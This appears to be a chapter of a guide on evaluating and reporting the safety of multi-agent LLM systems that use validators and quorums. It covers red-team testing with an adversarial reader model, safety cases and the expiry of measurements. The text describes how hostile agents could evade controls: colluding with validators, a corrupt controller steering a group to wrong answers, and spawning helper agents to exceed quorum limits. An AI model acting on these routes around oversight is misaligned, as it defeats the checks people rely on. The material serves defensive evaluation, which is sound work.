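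Many systems have one component that performs a task and another that checks its work for errors. Engineers tend to trust this arrangement more than voting among several versions of a program, because a checker can be much simpler than the component it checks. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that systems with a checker are no easier to assess than systems that use voting.

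A checker's coverage is the share of the main component's errors that it catches. (This is a different quantity from assumption coverage.) Popov and Strigini argue that coverage never belongs to the checker alone, because the main component determines which errors the checker sees. Let F be the main component's average error rate across all inputs and C the checker's average coverage across the same inputs. The rate of undetected errors is

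F × (1 − C) − cov,

where cov is the covariance between the error rate and the coverage. It is negative when the checker is weakest on the inputs that cause the most errors, and the undetected rate is then higher than the simple product.

Suppose half the company's letters are typed and half handwritten, and treat the validators together as the checker for an honest reader.

| Letters | Reader's error rate | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors |
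|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Average | 5% | 70% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the averages, 5 percent and 30 percent, gives 1.5 percent. The true figure is 2.3 percent, because bad handwriting makes both the reader and the validators more likely to fail. In other systems the covariance has the opposite sign, and the product is too high. The sign is unknown until someone measures it, so the product isn't a safe bound.

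Improving the main component can make the system worse. Suppose the reader errs on 5 percent of letters, mostly by garbling the address, and the validators catch 98 percent of those errors. Then 0.1 percent of letters lead to a wrong change. A new reader errs on only 1 percent of letters, but its mistakes are plausible house numbers, and the validators catch only 70 percent of them. Wrong changes rise to 0.3 percent. The only kind of improvement Popov and Strigini find certain to help is one that fixes errors on some inputs and adds no new ones. New versions of language models almost never come with that guarantee.

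They conclude that coverage measured by fault injection can in principle take any value between 0 and 1 if the faults or the workload change, so a laboratory figure needs an argument for why it should hold elsewhere. There is a good argument when the test exposes a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use, but of the same types and in the same pattern, because this produces more faults without changing their mix. They see no such argument for design faults in software, and they doubt that injected faults can even rank competing products correctly.

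An adversarial reader is the extreme case, since it can choose the errors that the validators miss. But if the red team writes the reader's outputs itself, within limits that the code enforces, the result doesn't depend on which reader model the company uses. The company could replace the reader and keep the worst-case result, although its measurements with an honest reader would be out of date. However, the red team may have missed an attack that a more capable reader would find.

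### Changes that call for a new test

According to Bensalem and colleagues, when a provider replaces the underlying model, the structure of the contracts carries over, but testers must estimate the success rates again from new runs. Similarly, a proof still holds after any change to parts it doesn't depend on. If the company replaces all seven validators, the proof that every database entry has five approvals still holds, but the rate of shared mistakes measured for the old validators no longer applies.

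| What changes | Example | What the company should redo |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A second planner, or a path that lets the planner write to validators directly | The two checks on assumptions and guarantees, then the red-team test |
| Permissions | The planner can open letters, or a model can read the archive | The inventory, then every test in which that model is adversarial |
| Interface | The address limit rises from 60 to 500 characters | The red-team test, including the practice stage |
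| Validator model or prompt | The provider updates family B | The red-team test and the measurement of shared mistakes |
| Reader model | A more accurate reader | The honest runs, and the red-team test if the new model could devise better attacks |
| Workload | The company starts accepting email | The honest runs and the red-team test, with emails |

Turning a sandbox into a safebox also requires a new test, because the controls must then block influence in the opposite direction. Showing that a hostile planner can't push a bad change past the validators doesn't show whether hostile validators could manipulate the planner if the company later decides to send it their comments.

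The new tests should use the assembled system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents in the configuration that the operator will deploy, over many rounds, because some failures take time to build up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that operators should test across deployments that share models or tools. If the company's billing department also rents family B, for example, one bad update could reach both systems on the same day. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading errors or leaks between agents. That claim is right about scores but too strong if it also covers proofs, since the five-approval rule holds however the models collude.

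The company can guard against unannounced changes to its rented models by asking for fixed versions, and by running the same few hundred test proposals every night and comparing the votes. A sudden shift in the votes is a good reason to test again. Steady votes are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update could leave the votes on those proposals the same and still let through an address that nobody has tried.

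## Reporting the evaluation and judging someone else's

The manager who decides whether to use the system probably won't have run the tests, so she needs a report that shows what the evaluators assumed, tried and left out.

### A completed report

Here is such a report for the revised system. Every figure in it is invented, and many come from the earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the reader is adversarial, the chance of any change not requested in the letter is at most 2 percent a month |
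| System tested | Seven validators with a quorum of five; the three from family B see the letter; fixed versions of all nine models |
| Distrusted | The reader and the four family A validators, working with an accomplice who posts letters |
| Trusted | The counting code, message software, database permissions, letter storage and planner; the family B validators are honest but can make mistakes |
| Threat model | Up to 60 characters of new text; knows the quorum and all prompts but not family B's votes; 20 rejected proposals and 50 accomplice letters a month |
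| Evaluators | An outside firm that the company paid |
| Red-team budget | Four people for six weeks, an automated attacker, and 20,000 practice attempts on a copy that showed every vote |
| Check on the red team | Found a planted flaw in nine of ten campaigns |
| Earlier runs | The red team beat two earlier designs |
| Honest reader, no safeguards | 97.0% of letters handled correctly |
| Honest reader, full safeguards | 96.8% handled correctly; no unrequested change in 150 months; reader suspended in three of them |
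| Adversarial reader, no safeguards | Succeeded in all 150 months |
| Adversarial reader, full safeguards | No success in 150 months; technical failures stopped 1% of attacks |
| Harm rate | 0%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.0% a month |
| Cost to useful work | 0.2 percentage points, and a suspension about once every four years |
| Known failure | The reader, family A and any one family B validator together |
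| Untested | An adversarial planner, alone or with the reader; requests by email |
| Decision | Use the system for 30 days while adding an eighth validator; the head of customer records accepts the remaining risk |

The report lists known failures separately from untested combinations. The known failure follows from counting votes, so confirming it doesn't require a red team, but what the reader and planner could do together is unknown.

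The 2 percent bound applies only while the threat model holds. The company earlier put the assumption coverage at 0.96, allowing 1 percent for each of four assumptions. But the threat model also leaves out an adversarial planner and a fault in the counting code. At 1 percent each, these lower the coverage to 0.94, so the chance of a month without harm is at least 0.98 × 0.94, or about 0.92. The manager should allow for a monthly risk of about 8 percent if the reader is adversarial.

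The line on earlier runs is easy to leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of questions for people who report AI tests, asks whether evaluators tested previous versions of a model without reporting the results. A system with a harm rate of exactly 2 percent would pass a 150-month test about 5 percent of the time. If the company ran the test five times and reported only the best result, that chance would rise to 22 percent. The two defeats in the table are less worrying because the company changed the design after each one, but the manager should still know about them.

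She should also know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 25 papers to recommend that an audit report cover who ran the audit, what they tested, how they tested it, what access they had, how they protected the audit's integrity and who reviewed it. The company's report is weakest on the last two. The check on the red team is also weaker than it looks, because nine successes in ten campaigns are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent.

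### The report's place in a safety case

The report covers one kind of harm and one group of adversarial components, so the decision to use the system needs a broader argument, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

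*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The company's main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for changing customer records in response to letters. This claim depends on several smaller ones.

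| Smaller claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested changes are rare when every component is honest | 150 months with an honest reader | Supported |
| They are rare when the reader is adversarial | The red-team test | Supported within the threat model |
| They are rare when the planner is adversarial | None | Open |
| Nothing reaches the database without five approvals | The proof about the counting code and a search for other write credentials | Supported |
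| A limit of 2 percent a month is low enough | None | Open |

The red-team test supports only the second row. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, likewise says that a safety case requires assessing the full set of safety techniques and how components interact with one another and the outside world.

The last row is easy to overlook. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp and lists objections that could defeat the case. One unresolved objection is that nobody has derived the case's main target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

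The example company's limit has the same problem. Two percent a month allows a 21.5 percent chance of at least one unrequested change in a year, if the months are independent. To judge whether that is acceptable, the company also has to estimate how likely the reader is to be adversarial, which the test did not measure. The yearly risk from an adversarial reader is about 1 in 4,600 if that probability is 1 in 1,000, and more than 1 in 10 if it is one half.

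Another way to justify a limit is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which a model replaced one of the two people who scored bids for contracts. Over 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8 percent for the mixed pairs and 3.0 percent for the human pairs. They conclude that the mixed pairs were no worse and perhaps slightly better. A gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is weak evidence for "slightly better", and reviewers can agree on a score that is wrong. The company could do a sounder comparison because it knows the correct change for each old letter. It could compare the honest system with an honest clerk, but it should compare a system with an adversarial reader with a dishonest clerk to be fair.

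Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that rest mainly on tests at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. This is a fair criticism of a red-team result on its own, but it has less force against the company's whole case, which also relies on design decisions such as the 60-character limit and the choice to show family B the letter. The red team measured how well those decisions work.

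A safety case also names the person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that in Britain this person must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adding an eighth validator from a third family, with a quorum of six, would remove the known failure and raise the number of model calls per letter from nine to ten. The head of customer records would find it hard to argue that one more call is grossly disproportionate, so the decision requires the company to add the validator and then repeat the test.

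### When the result expires

*The Honest Quorum Problem* treats a measurement of validators' shared mistakes as a credential that can expire or be withdrawn. Its "risk profile" lists the kind of work covered, the validators and their versions, the quorum, the estimated numbers of mistaken and unusable votes with confidence intervals, any overlap in the validators' sources, and an expiry date, typically 30 days away.

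Before each vote, software checks the request and the validators against the profile. If either doesn't match, or the profile has expired, the software sends the request to a person or stops it. The company's code could do the same, so that enforcing the expiry date doesn't depend on someone remembering to read a document.

He and Yu would withdraw a profile early if a model, tool or document source changed, if response times or abilities fell outside agreed limits, or if an outside audit found a wrong approval.

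They would also measure again if the work moved outside the stated domain or a new attack revealed a shared weakness. If the company started accepting email, the profile would no longer apply, even on its second day.

The 30-day limit is a rule of thumb that the paper doesn't derive. Repeating the full red-team test every month would be far too expensive, because it takes up to 1.35 million model calls, up to 150 times the 9,000 the system itself makes in a month. Measuring the validators' shared mistakes on 300 bad proposals takes only 2,100 calls, which is reasonable every month. The full test can wait until the system changes, but attackers improve even when it doesn't, so the company should also schedule a new red team at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.

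When a profile expires, He and Yu suggest either raising the quorum or sending requests to people. With one of the seven validators assumed to be Byzantine, their formula gives a temporary quorum of six. That quorum would block a bad change only if at most four honest validators approved it by mistake. An expired profile is poor evidence of how many would make that mistake, so sending requests to a clerk is safer.

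### Planning for a broken assumption

Expiry dates deal with assumptions that might have gone out of date, but the company also needs a plan for what to do if it discovers that one was false. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, makes this point about computers that control aircraft and cars with no mechanical backup. He calls the written list of faults that a system must tolerate the most important document in its design. Faults outside the list can still happen, such as a burst of interference that stops all communication and disables several computers at once, so the designer also needs what he calls a "never-give-up" strategy for handling them.

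A car on a motorway has to keep steering through such an event, but the company can stop and have its code refuse all writes while a clerk handles the letters. Noticing that an assumption has failed is harder than stopping. Kopetz requires the list of faults to include how the system detects each failure and how long detection and recovery take, and the company's threat model includes neither.

Two cheap measures would help. Each night, the company could compare the database with the code's log. Any change missing from the log was made by something other than the code, perhaps using a stolen credential. The company could also send a notice to the customer's old address after every change. This would catch a false address that five validators had approved, but only after the customer read the notice and complained.

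Stopping the system doesn't repair the damage. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security by Yang, Xu and colleagues, points out that harmful effects may already have spread into memory, files and credentials. By the time customer 4417 complains, the false address may be on a shipping label and in a note that the planner will read next month. The plan should list every place that receives data from the customer record, so somebody can correct them all.

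### Checks for a reader

Most published evaluations include much less information. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that only 18 gave the exact number of agents and 32 gave information about the models. A reader can still learn a lot by asking five questions.

| Question | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Did the attackers know the defence, have time to adapt to it, and succeed against something? | A weak red team |
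| Which parts behaved honestly in every run? | A hidden trusted part |
| What do the supposedly independent parts share, and did anyone test them failing together? | An untested shared cause |
| How well did the system work when nobody attacked it? | A missing honest baseline |
| Does the tested system have the same connections, permissions and models as mine? | A result borrowed from another architecture |

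An unstated assumption that one component is trustworthy can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Puppeteer, a system in which a central controller directs the other agents, on a multiple-choice exam. Puppeteer's score fell from 84.3 to 13.7 percent when the controller was the one adversarial agent among the five. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the controller was steering the group towards wrong answers. An evaluator who corrupted only the other agents would have missed this drop.

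Some evaluations make clear which parts of the system are trusted. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies an orchestrator that takes advice from four subagents. It states that the attacker can alter one subagent's context or the model name that the orchestrator sees, while the models themselves, the permissions and the tools stay fixed. A reader who doesn't trust the tools can see that the results don't cover that risk.

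An evaluation may include an honest baseline that is too small. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses several test sets, one of which has 1,000 attacks but only 99 ordinary tasks. A system that completed all 99 could still fail on 3 percent of ordinary work. Another useful baseline is a single agent facing the same attack, because without it readers can't tell whether working in a group made the problem worse. In Yang and colleagues' audit, six of the 21 evaluations for which this comparison made sense included it.

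Percentages in borrowed results often look comparable when they aren't. The test sets in *MAS-Guard* define attack success in different ways. One averages a score from an automated verifier, while another counts how often a particular malicious tool runs, so readers can infer little about one from a 10 percent rate on the other.

Whether the group's membership can change during a run also matters. 42 of the 44 audited evaluations fixed the set of agents before the run began. Suppose a system tolerates one adversary among seven agents, which is within the classical limit of two. If that adversary can start three helpers that also vote, four of the ten agents are adversarial, which exceeds the limit of three for a group of ten.

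### The checks applied to SecMAS

Wang and colleagues' evaluation of SecMAS, the rule that compares written answers with one another, is a good one to apply the checks to because its results were so strong. In their setting, a manager agent divides a task into pieces, gives each piece to a group of agents and uses SecMAS to choose one answer from each group.

The red team does well on the first check. One model writes candidate answers for the malicious agents, a copy of the manager combines them with the honest answers, and another model scores the outcome and suggests improvements. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. The attack can adapt to whatever rule the manager uses, and it beat the older rules, so its failure against SecMAS is some evidence that the defence works. However, the same researchers designed the attack and the defence, and a rival with a reason to break SecMAS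 might find an attack they missed.

The hidden trusted part of SecMAS is the manager, which chooses the pieces, hands them out and writes the final answer. The attacker controls only agents that report to the manager, so the experiments give no reason to expect SecMAS to withstand a corrupt manager, and Puppeteer's collapse is a reason to worry about one. Another trusted part is the model that measures how similar two answers are.

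The evaluation is weakest on the possibility that several agents are dishonest for the same reason. SecMAS depends on most agents in a group being honest, but Wang and colleagues say that different parties may run the agents and that a malicious party may control all of its own. If one supplier runs six of the ten agents, a single dishonest supplier breaks the assumption, so a buyer should find out how many suppliers there are before considering the number of agents.

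The evaluation includes a baseline with no attack, in which SecMAS did about as well as the existing rules, so it did not achieve its security by refusing to answer.

The result is good evidence for a buyer who has a trustworthy manager and ten agents from unrelated suppliers, each writing its own answer. It is weaker evidence for the example company, where seven validators from two families vote on a proposal that somebody else wrote. SecMAS would show that the approvals all resemble one another, but they would also do so if all of them were wrong.
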